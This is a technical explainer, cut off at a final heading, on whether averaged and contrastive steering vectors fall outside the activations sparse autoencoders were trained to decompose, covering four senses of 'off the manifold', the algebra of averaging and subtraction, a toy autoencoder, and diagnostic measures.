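# Whether averaged activation vectors fall outside what sparse autoencoders were trained to decompose

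## Sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and what "off the manifold" can mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks each internal vector of a language model into a few parts drawn from a large learned list. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs because many of the parts correspond to something a person can name, such as a landmark or a part of speech. They train an SAE on vectors a model produces while processing ordinary text, one for each token (a word or piece of a word).

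Researchers also give SAEs averages over many prompts, and differences between two such averages. Many of these vectors work as steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its internal state. Whether an SAE is a suitable tool for finding out what they contain depends on how closely they resemble the vectors it was trained on. Researchers who doubt the resemblance usually say that an averaged vector lies "off the manifold" of activations. That phrase has at least four meanings in the literature, and a vector can be off the manifold in one sense and on it in another.

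### The residual stream and the autoencoder

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a vector for each token of its input. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Here, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. It is a list of numbers, a few hundred long in small models and 4,096 long in Llama 3.1 8B. Attention heads copy information between positions, so the activation at a token also carries information about the text before it.

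Steering works mechanically because the stream is additive. If a researcher adds a vector to it, later layers process that vector just as they would one written by an earlier layer. The additive structure also makes the stream hard to read. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything. Models also seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. An SAE is meant to undo superposition by mapping activations into a much larger space in which most entries are zero.

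The SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation a, with n numbers, into a code f(a) with M numbers, where M is much larger than n. The decoder rebuilds an approximation â from the code:

f(a) = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f(a) + b_dec

Each of the M entries of the code is a latent (many papers say "feature"). Latent i has its own row in W_enc. The encoder takes the dot product of that row with the activation, adds the latent's entry in the encoder bias b_enc, and passes the sum through the activation function σ. Latent i also has its own column in W_dec, a direction d_i in activation space. So the reconstruction is a constant plus a weighted sum of directions:

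â = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

The full set of directions is called the dictionary. One widely used public SAE for layer 14 of Google's Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 latents, of which an average of 173 are active per token. The number of active latents is called the L0.

The function σ keeps most entries at zero and has three common versions. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold θ and keeps a sum only if it exceeds θ, setting it to zero otherwise. TopK keeps the k largest positive sums for each input and sets the rest to zero. If four latents have sums of 5, 2, 0.5 and −3, ReLU returns 5, 2, 0.5 and 0; JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 returns 5, 2, 0 and 0; and TopK with k = 1 returns 5 and three zeros. A variant called BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch during training, so one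 token may use more latents than another, and switches to JumpReLU with a single global threshold after training. All of these rules set the −3 to zero. Because no latent can be negative, the decoder can add a latent's direction but cannot subtract it.

Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction accurate and the code sparse. In the simplest version, which *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) writes out, the loss for one activation is

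‖a − â‖² + β‖f(a)‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latent values, and the constant β sets the strength of that penalty. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the sparsity can come from the activation function instead of a penalty, as with TopK.

The loss is an average over a collection of activations, so the choice of collection affects what the encoder learns. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) collect the kind of data SAEs commonly train on. They run web documents through a language model and record the residual stream at a middle layer, at every position except the marker that opens the sequence. Their collection holds a billion activations, each from a single token in a single document. Training on such data pushes the encoder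 towards good codes for vectors of that kind and does not directly constrain its behaviour on other vectors. The encoder still returns a code for any list of n numbers, and nothing in the code itself marks the input as unusual.

### How the pooled vector, the contrast vector and the steered activation are made

A pooled vector is a plain average of activations, with nothing subtracted. If X is a set of prompts and a(x) is the activation at a chosen layer and position of prompt x, the pooled vector is

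p = (1/|X|) Σ a(x), summed over x in X

The main case is the task vector. A few-shot prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" gives a model examples from which to infer the task, here producing a word's opposite. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) average the last-token activations over many such prompts for one task, then add the result to the residual stream while the model processes a new word with no examples before it. If the model produces the new word's opposite, the average must have carried information about the task. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) build task vectors the same way from the activations at the arrow tokens, then try to decompose them with SAEs.

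The name "task vector" also covers other things. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) applied the term to activations in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, but their task vector is a single activation from a prompt that ends in a dummy query, and they overwrite the activation in the new prompt with it rather than adding it. The "function vector" of Todd and colleagues is a sum of average outputs from a small number of attention heads, which they select for their causal effect on the task. It is also an average over prompts, but it is not a whole activation because it leaves out the token embedding and whatever every other component wrote to the residual stream. In this report, "task vector" means the pooled residual-stream version.

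A contrast vector is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another. This is what most people mean by a steering vector. The standard recipe is Contrastive Activation Addition, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each question x comes with an answer y₊ that shows the behaviour and an answer y₋ that shows its opposite, and

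v = (1/|X|) Σ [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)], summed over x in X

One of their questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and less formal language, and asks if it consents. Option A is yes and option B is no. The researcher makes two copies of the question, ends one with "(A)" and the other with "(B)", records the activation at the answer letter in each, and subtracts the second from the first. Whatever the two copies share should largely cancel. The difference between the letters does not cancel within a pair, so Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, randomise which letter marks the corrigible answer and average over pairs to remove it.

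Each question appears once on each side, so the mean of the differences equals the difference of the two means, and researchers can drop the pairing. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts responses to biomedical questions with responses to general instructions, and averages over every response token, so long responses count for more than short ones. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) contrasts responses under instructions that encourage a character trait with responses under instructions that discourage it. The second set can also be general text. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the mean activation on a sample of training text from a pooled vector, which gives a contrast vector without using an opposite behaviour.

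An activation and a pooled vector are both positions in activation space, while a contrast vector is the displacement from one average to another and is naturally used to move some other point. Feeding a contrast vector to an SAE treats it as a position measured from the origin, and the way it is computed gives no reason to think that an activation lies there.

A steered activation is the result of the move:

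ã = a + αv

Here a is an activation from a real prompt and α sets the strength. Hiramatsu and colleagues first scale v to length one and then choose α as a multiple of the average length of an activation, which makes strengths comparable across vectors. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while Jorgensen and colleagues add it only at the final token. When the vector is added at many positions, attention carries its effects forward, so at later tokens a already differs from what the unsteered model would have computed.

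Papers on steering often say that it pushes activations off the manifold, and papers on SAEs often say that steering vectors are out of distribution. The first claim is about the steered activation ã, and the second is about the steering vector v. Whatever v is, a small enough α keeps ã arbitrarily close to the original activation a. So v can be an unsuitable input for an SAE while ã is an ordinary activation, and evidence about one needs a further argument before it applies to the other.

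### Why decompose a steering vector

The recipe for a contrast vector guarantees that it separates two sets of prompts, but not that it separates them only by the intended trait. The corrigibility questions are all about changing how a language model behaves, so, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge, the resulting vector may contain directions for computer science and language modelling as well as corrigibility. A readable list of the vector's parts would expose such confounds. It might also explain why some behaviours respond to steering much less than others, and why vectors that work alone often fail in combination. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tries to explain the uneven results geometrically. The most practical hope is to steer with a cleaner vector, made by removing the unwanted parts and adding up the rest. Hiramatsu and colleagues motivate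 this by citing a "happiness" vector that also made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. All of these uses require the listed parts to actually be in the vector, and Mayne and colleagues found that passing a steering vector directly through an SAE gives a misleading list.

### Four meanings of "off the manifold"

In geometry, a manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, like the surface of the Earth. Interpretability researchers use the term more loosely, starting from the idea that activations fill only a small part of the space available to them, but they differ on what that part is.

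**Reachability.** In the strictest sense, a vector is on the manifold if some prompt produces exactly that vector. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies steered activations in this sense. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts are at most countable, and so are the activations they produce. Activation space is a continuum, so almost every point in it is a hole, the paper's term for a point that no prompt produces.

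That alone does not show that a steered activation differs from every prompt's natural activation, since the steering vector comes from the same model as the activations. The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and the natural activation of some other prompt as a function of the model's parameters. For the architectures the authors consider, this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The authors construct parameters for which the distance is positive, so the function is not zero everywhere. An exact match therefore has probability zero in a model with randomly drawn initial parameters, and they argue that ordinary training preserves this. The result covers contrast vectors built from at least two prompts on each side.

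The theorem is sound but has little bearing on SAEs, because it concerns whether a vector is exactly reachable, while what matters for an encoder is how close the vector is to real activations. A real activation displaced by a millionth of its length would also fail the test of exact reachability, but no SAE would respond to it differently. The activations of new documents are not in the SAE's training set either, and the SAE is supposed to handle those.

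In the **density** sense, a vector is off the manifold if tokens drawn at random from a large body of text rarely produce activations near it. Luo and colleagues use the term in this sense for heavily steered activations. They train a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on their billion activations. To repair a steered activation, they add noise to it and let the network remove the noise, which moves the vector back towards where real activations lie. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes only that activation space has a "typical region" and that capability falls as steering moves away from it, without specifying the region's shape.

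This is the closest of the four meanings to what machine learning researchers call "out of distribution". It is a matter of degree and depends on the body of text, so an activation from a page of computer code may be rare for an SAE trained mostly on news. Kharlapenko and colleagues mean density when they say that task vectors are out of distribution for SAEs, because a task vector combines information from many residual streams and each of an SAE's training inputs comes from only one. Mayne and colleagues say that contrast vectors are also out of distribution, but for different reasons.

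**The concept curve.** Some families of concepts have an order, and their activations can reflect it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ask a model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They compress the activations to 64 dimensions, average those with the same correct answer, and fit a smooth curve through the seven averages. The curve forms a loop for weekdays and months but stays open for ages and letters of the alphabet. They treat this curve as the activation manifold, so a straight line from Tuesday to Friday leaves the manifold by cutting across the inside of the loop. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) fits a similar loop for weekdays in the full residual stream, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also treats temperature and hue as manifolds.

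A curve of this kind is specific to one family of concepts, at one layer, for one style of prompt. No one can say whether a corrigibility vector lies on "the" manifold in this sense until someone proposes a family of concepts that includes corrigibility.

**Dictionary fit.** The last meaning refers to the SAE itself. A vector u passes if there is a code with few active latents, all of them non-negative, for which

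u ≈ b_dec + Σ f_i d_i

Any k latents define a wedge of activation space with its tip at b_dec, and a vector has a good sparse code if it lies close to one of these wedges. The cutoffs for closeness and for k are conventions, though the reconstruction error and L0 of real activations give a fair benchmark. The result can change with the dictionary. Even when a good code exists, the encoder makes only a single pass, with weights fitted to real activations, and can miss a code that a slower search over the same dictionary would find. A poor output from the encoder is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary lacks the right directions.

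The four tests give different results even on simple examples. The average activation over all questions whose answer is Monday sits on the weekday loop, because the fitted curve passes through the averages, but there is no reason to expect any prompt to produce it exactly. A real activation from one of those questions is produced by a prompt, but it normally lies somewhat off the curve, since individual activations scatter around their average. The average over all seven days lies off the curve, near the middle of the loop, and the density there depends on whether other text produces activations in that region.

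A vector can also fit the dictionary well but lie in a region of low density, or the reverse. The dictionary can perfectly reconstruct the sum of b_dec and a large multiple of one decoder direction using a single latent. Real activations in the Gemma SAE described above use 173 latents on average, so such a vector is probably nothing like them. Conversely, every prompt produces an activation at the beginning-of-sequence token, but an SAE trained on data that excludes this token, as Luo and colleagues' training set does, may reconstruct that activation badly.

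The sign of a contrast vector depends on which set of prompts the researcher labels positive. Swapping the two sets turns v into −v without adding or removing information, but a sparse autoencoder that can only add dictionary directions, not subtract them, may reconstruct one vector well and the other badly.

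## What averaging and subtraction do to an activation

Simple algebra is enough to predict much of what averaging and subtraction do to an activation, without running a model. Both usually give a vector shorter than a typical activation. But they remove different parts of the activation, and an SAE's encoder responds differently to each removal. The round numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, not measured.

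### Why an average is shorter than the activations behind it

Write each activation from a set of prompts as a = μ + e, where μ is the mean activation for the set and e is whatever is particular to one prompt. The e parts average to zero. Their average squared length is the total variance s², which equals the sum of the variances of the individual coordinates. The cross term between μ and e also averages to zero, so a typical activation has squared length |μ|² + s². Averaging N independent activations leaves μ alone and divides the variance by N, so the expected squared length of the pooled vector p is

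E|p|² = |μ|² + s²/N

If |μ|² is 6,400 and s² is 3,600, a typical activation has length 100. An average of ten has length about 82, and an average of a hundred has length about 80. Averaging more prompts barely reduces the length further.

The formula assumes independent samples, but neighbouring tokens in one document share a topic and a style. If their e parts have an average correlation of ρ, averaging leaves a variance of s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N], which never falls below ρs². With ρ = 0.1, averaging a hundred tokens leaves a variance of 392 instead of 36.

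The amount of shortening depends on the ratio γ = |μ|/s. An average over many activations has γ/√(1 + γ²) times the length of a typical activation, which is 0.8 in the example. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured γ at 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, after rescaling every activation to a common length. In GPT-2, their example of a model with a small mean, γ is below 1, so an average over general text should be less than 71% as long as a typical activation. In the protein model AlphaFold3, γ is about 15, so an average should be almost as long as a typical activation. Prompts for a single task resemble one another more than random documents do, so a task vector should shrink less than an average over general text.

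The length of an averaged activation alone gives little information about what averaging removed. Jorgensen and colleagues split an activation into three parts: the behaviour that a set of prompts shares, an offset that is present whatever the text is (the default component), and a remainder that differs from prompt to prompt. Averaging removes the remainder and keeps the other two parts.

The component that activations share regardless of topic can dominate an averaged vector. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up the vocabulary tokens that scored highest for each average. At layer 29, the top five were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the mean activation on general text, the top tokens included "enchanted" and "mystical" for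 fantasy, and "victorious" and "triumph" for sports. The original averages already contained information about genre, but the shared component kept it from showing in the top five tokens.

The default component varies in size between models. The cosine similarity between activations from unrelated text is one way to gauge it, since only their common mean should make them point the same way. In the example with lengths of 100 and 80, that similarity is about 0.64. Jorgensen and colleagues found substantial similarity in the residual streams of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX and much less in Llama 2.

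### What subtraction removes and what it leaves

In a contrast vector v, the default component cancels but the sampling noise does not. If Δ is the true gap between the two means and each side has N independent prompts, then

E|v|² = |Δ|² + 2s²/N

If the true gap has length 10, s² is still 3,600, and each side has 100 prompts, the expected squared length of the contrast vector is 100 + 72. The vector is then about 13 long, and sampling noise makes up 42% of its squared length. In either average, the noise is only 36, less than 1% of the squared length of a pooled vector. Subtraction removes the large common part, so noise makes up a much larger share of what remains. If an SAE decomposed this contrast vector perfectly, much of its code would represent chance effects of which prompts the researcher picked. The researcher would need about 650 prompts a side to reduce the noise to 10% of the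 squared length.

Matched prompts leave less noise because most of the question-specific content cancels in the subtraction. If the question-specific parts of a question's two activations have correlation r, the noise term falls from 2s²/N to 2s²(1 − r)/N. With r = 0.9, the noise term falls from 72 to 7.2, the vector has length 10.4, and noise makes up 7% of its squared length.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, provides measurements to compare with the formula, taken from 36 behaviours at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. For the behaviours that steer best, the difference within a single pair is about twice as long as the steering vector, and for those that steer worst it is more than four times as long. The steering vector is shorter because the differences point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged. If single differences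 are four times as long as the true gap, the variance between pairs is about 15 times the gap's squared length, and the formula predicts that a vector from 100 pairs has a cosine similarity of about 0.93 to the gap. The thesis compared vectors from smaller samples with one from 500 pairs, and for most behaviours the similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. When the prompts contained an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and ended before the answer, ten pairs were enough to pass 0.95 for most behaviours. So sampling noise is probably a minor part of a contrast vector built from a few hundred matched pairs, though it could be a large part of one built from two unmatched sets.

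Larger samples do not remove systematic differences between the two sets being subtracted. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) introduced such a difference deliberately. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text for the concept, fluency and relevance, and built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They subtracted the average over all concepts from the average for each concept. With the skewed set, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. More prompts from the skewed set would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. An SAE that returned topic latents for that vector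 would be decomposing it correctly, so latents that look irrelevant do not alone show that the SAE has failed.

When researchers have no matched prompts, a common fallback is to subtract the mean activation of the whole dataset from the mean of the examples that show the behaviour. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) uses this method for reasoning models.

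If a fifth of the dataset shows the behaviour, subtracting the whole dataset's mean from the mean of those examples gives a vector with the same direction as the difference between the means with and without the behaviour, but 80% of its length. The default component still cancels, but this subtraction lacks the protection that matched questions give against noise and confounds.

Subtraction is well justified for steering. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that adding the mean difference to negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. Subtraction can also improve results. When Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the general mean from pooled task vectors in GPT-J, average accuracy on six tasks at layer 15 rose from 29.2% to 45.7%. Neither result requires the vector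 to resemble an activation, and subtraction removes something that every SAE training input contained.

### Averages keep their dictionary directions but lose sparsity

Suppose each activation equals b_dec plus a sum of a few of the SAE's dictionary directions with non-negative coefficients. The average activation is then b_dec plus a sum of the same directions with averaged coefficients. These are also non-negative, so the dictionary can represent the average without any subtraction. This also works when the individual reconstructions are only approximate, because the error from averaging their coefficients is never larger than the average size of their errors.

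An averaged code is less sparse than the codes that went into it, because a latent is non-zero in the average if it was active for even one prompt. The Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 16,384 latents has an average of 173 active per token. If every latent were equally likely to fire and the prompts were unrelated, averaging ten prompts would give about 1,650 non-zero latents, and averaging a hundred would give about 10,700. The true counts should be lower because real prompt sets share content and real latents differ greatly in how often they fire, but adding prompts can never reduce the count.

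Averaging activations makes the result both less sparse and shorter, because it preserves the total of the latent values but spreads it over more latents. One latent with value 4 and a decoder direction of length one contributes a vector of length 4. Ten latents with value 0.4 each have the same total, but if their directions are at right angles, together they contribute a vector of length only 1.3.

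The averaged code may not be the sparsest code for the averaged vector. A dictionary has more directions than activation space has dimensions, so many codes can produce the same vector, and one direction for "animal" might replace fifty for particular animals. For a contrast vector, the corresponding code is the difference of two averaged codes. Latents equally active on both sides cancel, which makes the code sparser, but latents more active on the negative side get negative values, which an SAE cannot produce.

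### A toy autoencoder: pooling before or after encoding

Even when a code exists, the encoder can fail to find it, as a toy SAE with a ReLU shows. Every activation has a default component of strength 10 and one content direction, such as "cat" or "dog", at strength 4. All the directions are at right angles to one another. Latent D has weight −1 on the default component and a bias of +10. Each content latent has weight 1 on its own direction and a bias of −1.

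For a real activation about cats, D receives −10 + 10 = 0 and stays off. The cat latent fires at 4 − 1 = 3. The dog latent receives 0 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the code correctly has only the cat latent active.

Now average over prompts of which half are about cats and half about dogs. The pooled vector has a default component of 10, cat at 2 and dog at 2, so the encoder gives each content latent 2 − 1 = 1. If the researcher encodes each activation first and averages the codes, each latent is 3 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages to 1.5. The gap widens as the prompts become more varied:

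| Equally common contents | Strength of each in the average | Latent value, pooled first | Latent value, encoded first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

With ten contents, the pooled vector still contains all ten directions, but each is too weak to overcome the bias of −1, so the encoder returns an empty code. A low L0 therefore doesn't show that a pooled vector contains few directions.

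The same filtering can be useful to someone looking for a task direction. If ten few-shot prompts share that direction at strength 4 but differ in their words, the pooled vector gives the task latent a value of 3 and the word latents zero. But a feature present at strength 4 in only one of five prompts averages 0.8 and disappears too. Pooling first favours what the prompts share and discards what only some of them contain, whether or not it matters to the model's behaviour.

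Averaging activations before encoding them can give a different result from encoding them first and averaging the latents, because the encoder switches latents on and off. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) describes the geometry for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. Each possible set of active latents has its own convex region of activation space, and inside a region the SAE is a linear map plus a constant. Such a map preserves averages, and convexity keeps the average of points in a region inside that region. The two orders therefore agree whenever all the activations share the same active latents. When they don't, averaging first with a ReLU encoder can lower a latent's value but never raise it, because inputs below zero pull the average down but count as zero after encoding. With JumpReLU, averaging first can raise or lower the value. For example, with a threshold of 1 and inputs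 of 0.5 and 2, averaging first gives 1.25 and encoding first gives 1. TopK allows only k active latents, so encoding an averaged vector that contains more than k features must drop some of them.

Some nonlinear steps are less sensitive to averaging. One is normalisation, which rescales an activation before a layer uses it. For each of the 1,000 most common tokens in a sample of web text, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares normalising the average activation with averaging the normalised ones, in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. The two results point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.9997, but their lengths differ by roughly 10 to 28% when the comparison includes the linear map that attention applies next. Normalisation mostly rescales a vector as a whole, so an average over similar activations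 keeps its direction. An SAE applies a cutoff to each latent separately, so it can delete one part of a vector while leaving another intact.

Some researchers already encode activations before combining them when they need a single code for a whole text. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) encodes each token, keeps its largest latents and adds up the codes.

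### The toy autoencoder with a contrast vector

Subtracting the average activation on dog prompts from the average on cat prompts cancels the default components, leaving cat at +4, dog at −4 and nothing else. The cat latent fires at 4 − 1 = 3, as it should. The dog latent receives −4 − 1 = −5 and outputs zero, so half of the contrast is missing from the code. D, which was off for every real activation, receives 0 + 10 and fires at 10, making it the largest latent in the code although it has nothing to do with cats or dogs. Reversing the subtraction swaps the values of the cat and dog latents but leaves D at 10. D also stays at 10 for any other pair of contents. Mayne and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 2B that behaves like D.

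A short identity explains this. Let z(x) = W_enc x + b_enc be the encoder's input to its latents, before the ReLU. Then

z(a₊ − a₋) = z(a₊) − z(a₋) + b_enc

The bias appears once in each term on the right, cancels between the first two, and remains in the third. For D, the sum is 0 − 0 + 10 = 10. For the dog latent, it is −1 − 3 − 1 = −5. Encoding the two sides before subtracting their codes avoids both problems in this toy example, giving D = 0, cat = 3 and dog = −3.

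The identity extends to any weighted sum of activations. If the weights add up to w, the encoder's input is the same weighted sum of the individual inputs, plus (1 − w) times the bias. No extra bias remains in an average, because its weights add up to 1, but the whole bias remains in a contrast vector, whose weights add up to 0. Multiplying the contrast vector by five makes the cat latent larger, but the weights still add up to 0 and D stays at 10. For a steered activation, the weights add up to 1, and D stays off.

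D's bias exactly offsets the default component, and training pushes real SAEs in that direction. Simon and colleagues split a latent's input into a constant part from the mean activation and a part that varies with the text. If a latent's weights point against a large mean, the constant part is strongly negative and the latent can never fire until the bias makes up the difference. They ran experiments on synthetic data that, like the toy, consist of a few non-negative directions plus a constant offset. The learned bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 training steps when γ was 5 or less, but only about 90% after two million steps when γ was about 20. They also found that latents can learn to reconstruct the mean themselves, faster than the bias does, so a real SAE may handle part of the default component with latents that fire on almost every input. A contrast vector would tend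 to switch those latents off.

Pooled and contrast vectors therefore need different corrections. In the toy example, removing the −1 bias from the content latents would recover all ten contents of the varied average but leave D at 10 for the contrast vector. Adding the default component back to the contrast vector would turn D off, but the dog latent would stay at zero.

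## Measuring whether a vector is unusual for a dictionary

The toy autoencoder's mistakes were visible because its contents were known, but nobody knows the correct decomposition of a real steering vector, so researchers rely on indirect measures. Some compare the vector with real activations before applying the SAE, and others examine the SAE's output or its effect on the model. Each can misclassify an unusual vector as ordinary, or the reverse.

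The worked examples use the same illustrative numbers as before. The mean activation on general text, μ, has length 80, the total variance s² is 3,600, and a typical activation has length 100.

### Length and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest measure compares a vector's length with the lengths of real activations at the same layer:

z = (|u| − average length) / (standard deviation of the lengths)

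Mayne and colleagues measured the lengths of 200,000 activations at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and found that their corrigibility vector was too short to fall within the distribution. Scaling the vector up would bring its length into range but would not restore the default component. A random vector scaled to the average length would also pass this test. For pooled vectors, the result depends on how much activation lengths vary. If the average length is 100, a pooled vector of length 80 is four standard deviations below average when the standard deviation is 5, but only one when it is 20.

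Mahalanobis distance takes direction into account. If Σ is the covariance matrix of real activations, the squared distance is

d²(u) = (u − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − μ)

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector u is from the mean along each principal axis, in standard deviations for that axis, then squares these values and adds them. *Genesis Steering* (2026) states that this distance measures density only if the distribution is elliptical, so that all points at the same distance are equally likely.

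A test that flags only large values of d² will miss averaged activations, because their distances are unusually small. The mean of d² over real activations equals the number of dimensions, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B. The expected value for an average of a hundred unrelated activations is a hundredth of that, about 23, and the value for μ itself is zero. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all real activations lie some way from their mean, so a distance far below normal is as unusual as one far above.

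Summing over the axes can also hide one extreme value. Suppose the default component lies along a single axis on which activations have a standard deviation of 8. The zero vector is then ten standard deviations from the mean on that axis and exactly at the mean on all the others, so its d² is 100. It therefore scores as far more typical than a real activation, even though it would activate the toy's latent D at full strength.

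*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports a similar failure in image classifiers. Images that produced short internal vectors, such as plain black images, tended to score as familiar. Vector lengths also varied far more than expected under a Gaussian distribution. Scaling every vector to length one before scoring improved detection of unfamiliar images across 44 models.

Another option is to fit μ and Σ to averaged vectors, so that each average is compared with other averages. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual text, shows a weakness of this approach with a toy example in which two sequences of quite different tokens have the same average. The comparison also measures something different, because a vector that is typical among averages may still be an unusual input for an SAE trained on single tokens.

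### Reconstruction error needs a baseline

The usual summary of an SAE's accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = E|a − â|² / E|a − μ|²

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports the explained variance, which is one minus this quantity. An SAE that always returned μ would explain 0% of the variance.

FVU describes a whole collection of activations. For a single vector, the researcher has to choose what to divide the error by, and this choice varies between papers. The table applies a reconstruction error of length 30 to three vectors: a typical activation, an average of a hundred unrelated activations, and a contrast vector of length 10 at right angles to μ.

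| Vector | Error as a share of its squared length | Share of its squared distance from μ | Share of the variance of real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical activation | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| Pooled vector | 14% | 2,500% | 25% |
| Contrast vector | 900% | 14% | 25% |

The same error on the contrast vector can look like a good reconstruction or nine times worse than returning nothing, depending on the divisor. The sensible divisor is the squared distance between the vector and the value it would have if it held no information. That value is zero for a contrast vector, so the first column applies, and μ for a pooled vector, so the second applies. An SAE would look accurate in the first column even if it rebuilt only the default component of a pooled vector and missed everything about the task.

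### Cosine similarity and the number of active latents

The cosine similarity between a vector and its reconstruction, u·û / (|u||û|), does not depend on their lengths. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, 19% of the vector's squared length is at right angles to the reconstruction, and rescaling the reconstruction cannot recover it.

A large shared mean inflates the cosine score. An SAE that always returned μ would get a cosine of 0.8 on a typical activation in the example. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) identifies the same flaw in using cosine to check whether two training runs find the same dictionary, because directions that stay close to the data mean look stable. Subtracting μ from both vectors before comparing them removes the problem. A contrast vector has no shared mean to inflate its score, so comparing its raw cosine with that of real activations makes the SAE look worse on contrast vectors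 than it is.

A vector's L0, the number of latents it activates, can be compared with the distribution over real tokens, except in a TopK SAE, which fixes L0 in advance. An abnormal L0 suggests that the vector is unusual, but unusual vectors can also have a normal L0. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) mention in a footnote to *Interim research report* that random directions activated between 10 and 20,000 latents, most often around 30. They assume that a real activation has about 100 active latents, so many random directions activate no more latents than a real activation would.

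### What the model does with the reconstruction

A researcher can also put â in place of a and see how the model's predictions change. If P is the original distribution over next tokens and Q is the distribution after the swap, the KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t)/Q(t)], summed over tokens t

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the version used in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, which compares the damage with that from replacing the activation by zeros:

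KL score = 1 − D(P‖Q_SAE) / D(P‖Q_zero)

"Loss recovered" does the same with the model's average loss on the true next token. Zeroing an activation usually ruins the model's predictions, so both scores come out high. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B explain 77.6% of the variance on held-out text and recover 98.3% of the loss. If zeroing raised the loss from 2.5 to 12.5, recovering 98.3% of that increase would still leave the loss 0.17 above normal, a noticeable drop in quality.

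Output measures can also conflict. The reconstructions in *ScopeSAE* (2026) have more than four times the KL divergence and nearly twice the error of those from a TopK SAE, yet they improve the model's next-token prediction. The paper attributes this to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that don't help prediction. Discarding them may be useful in a language model, but it makes the SAE worse at listing what a vector contains.

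Substitution also needs an activation to replace. A researcher can insert a pooled vector, then its reconstruction, at the same place in the same prompt and compare the two outputs. For a contrast vector v with reconstruction v̂, the nearest equivalent is to steer with αv in one run and αv̂ in another, where α sets the steering strength, and compare the behaviour. This test is the closest to what people want from the vector. Mayne and colleagues took up the subject partly because earlier reconstructions had so often failed it. A reconstruction can also fail because α is wrong or because it includes the decoder constant b_dec, which the original vector does not, so a fair test tries several values of α and runs with and without b_dec.

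Successful steering with a reconstruction is also ambiguous evidence, because the reconstruction can match the original vector's effect while leaving out part of what the original contained. Mayne and colleagues describe work on GPT-2 XL by Conmy and others, who found that deleting apparently irrelevant latents sometimes made a vector steer better.

### Low error does not make a decomposition right

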